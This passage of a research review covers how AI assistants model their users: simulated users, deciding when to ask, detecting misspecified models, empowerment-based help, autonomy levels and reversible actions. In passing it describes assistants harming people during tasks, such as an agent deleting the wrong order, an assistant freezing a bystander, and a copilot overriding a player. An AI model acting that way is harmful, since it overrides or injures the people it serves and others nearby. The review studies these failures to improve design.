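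Jain and Sandhu didn't train any agents, so their study doesn't show how large this effect is in practice. They also measured the simulators' obedience to instructions rather than their realism, and a simulator could follow every instruction and still sound nothing like a customer. Another language model judged the obedience, and one author checked only a small sample of its judgments.

### Making simulators more like people

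Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between how capable a language model is and how realistically it simulates users, outside OpenAI's GPT series. Assistants learn to be clear and cooperative, which is nearly the opposite of what playing an impatient customer requires.

Some researchers have trained models specifically to talk like users. Zhou and colleagues tested four, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most of the general-purpose models they highlight. One sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

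Prompting isn't an easy solution either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Across 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the mismatch for some of the worst-represented groups.

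The Minecraft player model worked better, perhaps because Laidlaw and colleagues built it from recordings of people doing the same task. The four specialised models had no such advantage on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving simulators with one set of human conversations and testing them on another, with different users and tasks. That would require developers to collect more human data, which many hoped to avoid.

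### Simulating reliance

Simulated users would be especially useful for predicting when people will follow an AI's advice, because reliance varies so much between people and situations. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu tried to reproduce an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The beginning expressed high, moderate or low confidence, and the questions covered five subjects, giving a rate of reliance for each of the 15 combinations.

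In a test that balanced the order of the two options, the most accurate simulated user, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. For college maths, it relied on the AI's confident answers 43.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. It relied on unconfident answers 13.5% of the time, close to the 14.6% for people. Other models made different mistakes. One never relied on the AI, and another relied on unconfident maths answers 83.3% of the time.

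Most of the models reproduced the basic finding that people rely more on confident answers. They were much worse at predicting how reliance differs between subjects. Mistral Small's error on these differences was 8.3 points, whereas assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Giving the simulated users varied personalities made one model more accurate on overall rates but less accurate on differences between subjects.

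Wang and Hu tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial models, which might do better. The human results are imprecise because they come from only 50 people, but random variation between groups that small would explain an average error of about 2.5 points, far less than 22.5.

### What simulation can show

The main argument for simulated users is practical. Jain and Sandhu estimate that the simulated users for one round of training, with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, would cost about $1,100. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed nine or ten minutes per task, so the same conversations would take people about 10,000 hours. Simulation also lets developers repeat a test after every change and reduces their need for private data from real users.

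Simulated users are most useful for finding faults. If an agent deletes the wrong order while talking to a patient, cooperative simulated customer, its developer can read the conversation, confirm that the customer wasn't to blame and fix a fault that could also affect real customers. The developer learns less from a test without failures, because the simulator may never do something that would cause a failure.

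Simulation can also help developers compare designs. In the Overcooked studies by Carroll and Zhang and colleagues, and in the Minecraft study, the agents that did best with a model of a person also did best with real people. This is good evidence that simulation can rank agents correctly in simple games with a clear score. It is less certain that language models playing customers can do the same, because both τ-bench studies tested only one agent with people. A comparison is probably safest when the agents differ in something unrelated to the user, such as how quickly they search a database. It is least safe when one agent asks more questions than the other, since simulated users give more information than real users do.

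Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Only tests with real users can show how often an agent will succeed and whether people will trust it or want to use it again. The participants also have to include the people the claim is about. A test with young speakers of Standard American English wouldn't have revealed how badly the retail agent served older speakers of African American English.

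## Designing for a model of the user that may be wrong

Even a developer who tests an assistant with the right people will misjudge some of its users. The assistant can limit the harm from wrong assumptions by asking before it acts, learning less from behaviour it can't explain, hedging between several theories of the user, or helping in ways that don't depend on knowing the goal. Designers can also make its mistakes easy to undo. Each method removes some assumptions about the user but relies on others.

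### Deciding when to ask

LookOut, a prototype from Microsoft Research, read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or create an appointment. For each message it estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes the rule behind the decision, which is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. For acting, this is

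$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

and the formulas for asking and waiting have the same form.

Suppose the right action saves the user 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 30, and a question takes 2. An assistant that asks will act only if the user says yes. If the action has probability $p$ of being right, acting saves an average of $10p - 30(1-p)$ minutes, asking saves $10p - 2$, and waiting saves none. The assistant should wait if $p$ is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and about 93%, and act if it is higher.

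An assistant that estimates a 95% chance of being right will act, because acting would save the user 8 minutes on average and asking would save 7.5. If the true chance is only 70%, acting loses the user 2 minutes on average, while asking would have saved 5, so overconfidence leaves the user 7 minutes worse off. An assistant that makes the opposite mistake, estimating 70% when the true chance is 95%, asks a needless question and leaves the user only half a minute worse off on average. With these numbers, a designer who doubts the assistant's probabilities should make it ask more often than the rule requires.

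This assumes that the user considers the question. If they approve everything without reading, asking at 70% leads to the same actions as before and wastes another 2 minutes each time. Asking is better than doing nothing only if the user considers at least 44% of the questions.

Horvitz also notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help does more harm when they are in a hurry. LookOut let users specify how much harm each mistake does or set the two thresholds themselves. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people spent more time on those before they wanted a calendar.

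An assistant that warns the user only when the probability of a mistake passes a threshold can speak up too late. In *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetrys*, Caglar and Sreedharan (2024) describe a cook who can use either of two ovens but doesn't know that oil has spilled near the right one. A one-way door leads to that side of the kitchen. An assistant that waits until the cook is probably heading for the spill will give its warning after the cook has gone through the door. By then the cook can still avoid the oil but can't go back to the other oven.

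If being trapped would waste 30 minutes of the cook's time and a warning would take one minute, the assistant should warn the cook at the door even if there is only a 4% chance they will go through. But a cook who keeps hearing about spills they were never going near may start to ignore the assistant. Caglar and Sreedharan also assume that the assistant knows what the cook wrongly believes, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

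### Training assistants to ask

Recent work applies the same reasoning to language models. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), compares the value of asking with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result, since a correction also reveals what they meant. It completed more tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives, including models fine-tuned to ask. Users can tell it how much they mind being asked questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single assistant to ask, answer, or give several answers at once, depending on the penalties set for it.

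Training can improve the questions as well as their timing. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for finishing the task and for asking good questions, and reports a success rate 80% higher than before training. However, another language model rates the questions, so the training could favour questions that it rates highly but people find annoying.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared a trained assistant with the untrained model in tests with people. The trained assistant's results came closer to the intended target. It asked fewer yes/no questions, and people hedged and speculated less in their answers. It also used 1,420 fewer tokens (pieces of words) per round, even after adjustment for the number of questions.

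That saving came from the model's hidden reasoning, which shrank by 1,551 tokens per round, while the text people had to read grew by 131 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The extra reading may be justified if the answers are better. But a developer who measures the burden of asking by counting questions will overlook it, because one long question can take more effort than three short ones.

### Noticing that no explanation fits

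An assistant asks only if it knows that it is unsure. The flight-booking assistant that knew nothing about cellos could be quite sure of itself, because it compared the explanations it had and never checked whether any of them was good. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way to check. The system stops treating $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula as fixed and estimates it together with the person's goal $\theta$:

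$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(a \mid \theta, \beta)\, b(\theta, \beta),$$

where $b$ is the system's belief before the person's action $a$ and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. If some goal explains the action well, high values of $\beta$ become more likely. If no goal does, $\beta$ falls towards zero, where every goal predicts the action equally well and the system learns nothing about the goal.

Suppose the flight-booking assistant thinks its user cares about either price or time, with equal probability, and scores three flights like this:

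| Flight | Value if she cares about price | Value if she cares about time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fastest | 0 | 1 |
| Room for a cello | 0.5 | 0 |

With $\beta$ fixed at 5, the assistant becomes 92% sure that she cares about price whether she books the cheapest flight or the one with room for her cello. If the assistant instead starts with a 50% belief that $\beta$ is 0, meaning that neither goal explains what she does, it becomes 75% sure that she cares about price after she books the cheapest flight. After she books the cello flight, it is only 55% sure, and it puts the chance that neither goal explains her choice at 89%.

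Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 12 people who pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. Sometimes the robot had a concept for what they were correcting, such as the cup's height above the table, and sometimes it didn't. When it lacked the concept, estimating $\beta$ brought the robot significantly closer to the behaviour people had been told to teach. When it had the concept, the robot performed about equally well with or without estimating $\beta$, so the extra caution had no clear downside.

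People also reported that the cautious robot learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it. They didn't find that it understood them or completed the task better, which makes sense because a robot with no concept of a tilted cup can't learn to hold the cup upright and can only avoid drawing wrong conclusions from the push.

The method fails when a wrong explanation fits the person's behavior. In another test, people moved the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot didn't know about. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot confidently learned from those to avoid laptops. The method would also fail for the shopper who sees only the flashy package. Bobu and colleagues warn that the problem grows as systems consider more possible goals, because one of them will nearly always fit a single action. Only a large and varied set of observations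 can then show that none of those goals fits all of the person's behavior.

A poor fit also doesn't show what is wrong. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula called for lowering it to table height at once. The robot's model included this goal, but the robot couldn't clearly identify it from one person's movement. It could after combining the movements of all 12 people.

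The system still has to decide what to do with an action it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it seems reasonable if someone nudged the arm by accident, but dangerous if they are pushing it away from their face. In the obedience simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that found its model inadequate kept following orders. The two ideas are compatible because an assistant can follow an instruction without learning from it. For example, it can book the flight with room for the cello without concluding anything about price.

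### Choosing cautiously among several models

A designer who can't tell which theory of the user is right can give the system several. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a person who asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and the person knows they will regret stopping there.

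Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 to this person and the vegan meal 10, and that they divide each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. When the shop is six steps away and the restaurant nine, the doughnut is worth 0.86 and the meal 1, so the person wants the meal. When the shop is one step away and the restaurant four, the doughnut is worth 3 and the meal 2, so they take the wheel and stop at the shop. A car that assumes steady preferences won't predict this, but one that considers several possible patterns of impatience, and updates its estimates when the person overrides it, can learn to make a short detour around the shop.

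The person can always override the car, so a wrong model can't force the detour on them. In simulations, the machine steered people towards better decisions as long as overriding it took enough effort that they accepted the detour. Çelikok and colleagues didn't test this with real people, who might reasonably object to a car that plans around their weaknesses.

A machine that chooses the best action on average across its models of the user can still be gambling. Suppose an agent cleaning up a desktop is 90% sure that the user wants the old files gone. Deleting them is worth 10 if the agent is right and −30 if the user wanted to keep them. Moving them to an archive folder is worth 5 in either case. Deleting is worth 6 on average, so the agent deletes. But if the true probability is 80%, deleting is worth only 2 on average, and the agent should have archived the files.

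A cautious agent doesn't rely on one probability. It considers a range of plausible ones, $\mathcal{P}$, works out how badly each action could do within that range, and picks the action with the best worst case:

$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_m p(m)\, v(a, m),$$

where $v(a,m)$ is the value of action $a$ if model $m$ describes the user. If the probability that the user wants the files gone could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, deleting has a worst case of 2 and archiving of 5, so the agent archives. If 90% was right after all, this caution costs 1 point.

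An agent that allows for too wide a range of users becomes useless. For anything it might do, including archiving, some conceivable user would object, so an agent that guards against all of them will leave the desktop alone. The designer has to decide which users are plausible enough to count, and that decision is itself a model of the user. The rule also doesn't protect a user whom none of the models describes.

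### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant could also stop guessing what the user wants and make it easier for them to do whatever they choose. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, base this on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens to them. For a person in situation $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A} \mid s)} I(\vec{A};\, S_T \mid s).$$

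Here $\vec{A}$ is the person's next $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the situation they end up in, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment, and someone boxed in by heavy crates has zero. Opening a door that is too small for the person, or a second door into the same room, doesn't increase empowerment.

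Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped in the middle of a grid by four blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant inferred the person's goal from two candidates. When the true goal was one of them, the assistant always succeeded and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When it wasn't, the assistant succeeded 55% of the time. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then stood beside the block, giving no further clues. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps. Inferring the goal is better when the list of candidates is short and includes the true goal, but worse when the true goal is missing.

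They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander with two automated copilots, one of which was trained with a bonus for empowerment. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers used a substitute. They simulated ten random flights from each position and made the bonus larger when the flights ended farther apart. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% of the time with the one trained without the bonus. The empowerment copilot mostly steadied the craft and slowed it down, which players found helpful. After the researchers corrected for the number of survey questions, players didn't report significantly more control with it.

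A spacecraft has more options open while hovering than after landing, so when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented landing. A more balanced weighting worked because the copilot was also rewarded for landing in the right place, so its designers had still given it a goal.

People don't always want more options. Someone who asks for help to stop gambling wants fewer ways to gamble, and the hungry driver is better off if the doughnut shop is out of reach. Finishing almost anything, from landing a spacecraft to signing a lease, means giving up alternatives. Empowerment is a sensible aim for an assistant that has little information about its user, but the assistant needs a way to detect when the user has made up their mind.

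### Empowerment in games, code and shared spaces

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method beyond small grids by introducing a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings, including the cooking game Overcooked. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to a coding assistant. Programmers have little influence when they type predictable code, so the assistant writes that code for them and stops when they have a decision to make.

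In training, the assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose combined probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the next three words have a probability of 0.9 each and the fourth has 0.3, the combined probabilities after each word are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant suggests three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

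Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% said they would rather use the one that stopped early. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made only about 208 suggestions per person, against 333, so people accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other's. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so it wrote less for them overall. People may have preferred it simply because it interrupted less.

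Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems, but they suggest that agents could likewise carry out steps the user would predictably have taken. That is riskier than completing text, because a programmer can ignore an unwanted suggestion, whereas an agent that wrongly predicts a shopper will buy the eggs they searched for, and buys them, has already spent the money. An agent would have to weigh how much harm a step could do as well as how predictable it is.

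Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helped one person on a small grid while a bystander pursued their own goals. They tested four kinds of assistant in 100 random layouts each. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, empowering the user left the bystander with less control than they would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

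Assistants that inferred the user's goal were no better for bystanders, at 49% to 96%. The 96% came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place and did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. A random assistant can get in people's way too, so these figures don't show how bystanders would fare with no assistant.

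When Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander, the bystander gained control in about half of the layouts where they had previously lost it, but the user reached fewer goals. Nobody had asked the bystander what they wanted, or the gym member whom an agent removed from a waiting list.

### Settings between manual and automatic

Users can correct for a wrong model if the design lets them decide how much to hand over to the system. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, describe a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the user. The levels in between differ mainly in what happens when the user does nothing. The table applies four of the levels to the egg purchase.

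| Level | What the system does | With the eggs | If the user isn't paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Narrows the options | Lists cheap eggs nearby | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Acts if the user approves | Fills the basket and asks before paying | Nothing happens, unless they approve without reading |
| 6 | Acts unless the user objects in time | Pays in ten minutes unless stopped | The eggs arrive |
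| 7 | Acts, then reports | Pays and sends a receipt | The eggs arrive |

If the user is absent, a level 5 system waits for approval and the user loses time, whereas a level 6 system treats the silence as consent and acts. A designer who doesn't know whether anyone is watching should therefore use level 6 only for actions that do little harm if they are wrong.

A single level of autonomy for a whole agent will be wrong for some of its tasks. A user may be happy for an agent to search shops freely but want to approve every payment. LookOut also varied how much it did according to how sure it was. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly, and argues that it saves people from undoing bad guesses.

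### Making mistakes cheap to undo

The assistant's beliefs about the user matter less when its actions are reversible. In the earlier example, a wrong action lost the user 30 minutes. If the user can undo it in 3, acting saves $10p - 3(1-p)$ minutes on average, which is more than asking saves when $p$ is above one third. The overconfident assistant that believed 95% when the truth was 70% now saves the user an average of 6.1 minutes by acting, compared with 5 by asking, so its overconfidence no longer does any harm.

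Designers can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. An agent can move photographs to a folder that empties after 30 days, save an email as a draft, or reserve a table instead of paying for a meal. Some actions have no reversible version; for example, a user can't take back an insulting post once its target has read it.

Undo also relies on the user noticing the mistake while they can still reverse it. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026), which is about agents that operate websites for people, points out that actions often change a page before the user can inspect the result. The final reports that coding agents write leave out too much to show what needs undoing. A list of changes that the software itself records, with a button to reverse each one, would be more reliable, but a user who trusts the agent may never open it.

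Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published the best-known guidelines for AI products in 2019, and these include many of the same recommendations. The 18 guidelines include making clear what the system can do, making it easy to dismiss and correct, and doing less when it is unsure of the user's goal. The researchers had 49 designers check 20 existing products against the guidelines. This test showed that designers could understand and apply them, but it didn't measure whether people did better with products that followed them. The preference for a coding assistant that stopped early is some evidence for doing less when unsure.

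### Testing the assumptions together

All of these methods rely on a person to answer a question, override a bad choice or press undo. Developers often test such safeguards one at a time, with people who are calm and have nothing else to do. In real use, whatever makes the assistant's model of the user wrong may also stop the user from correcting it.

Suppose an agent misunderstands 10% of requests but asks for approval before acting. Rested users in a test catch 95% of its mistakes, so 0.5% of requests lead to harm. Users in a hurry catch only 40%, so 6% of requests lead to harm. They probably also write vaguer requests, so the agent would misunderstand more than 10% of them. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness, since they left out the other warnings. A better test would combine a vague request, an outdated memory and a distracted user in the same session.

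Developers also can't rely on users to say when an assistant has taken over too much. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment or control. Tests therefore have to measure what happened to users as well as how satisfied they were.

Even when a small study shows that a method works for some people, it can't show that failures are rare. Bobu and colleagues tested 12 people aged 18 to 30 from a university campus, ten of them with a technical background. If 12 people use a system without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of users will have a failure, a developer would need to test about 300 people without a failure, and those people would have to resemble the system's eventual users.
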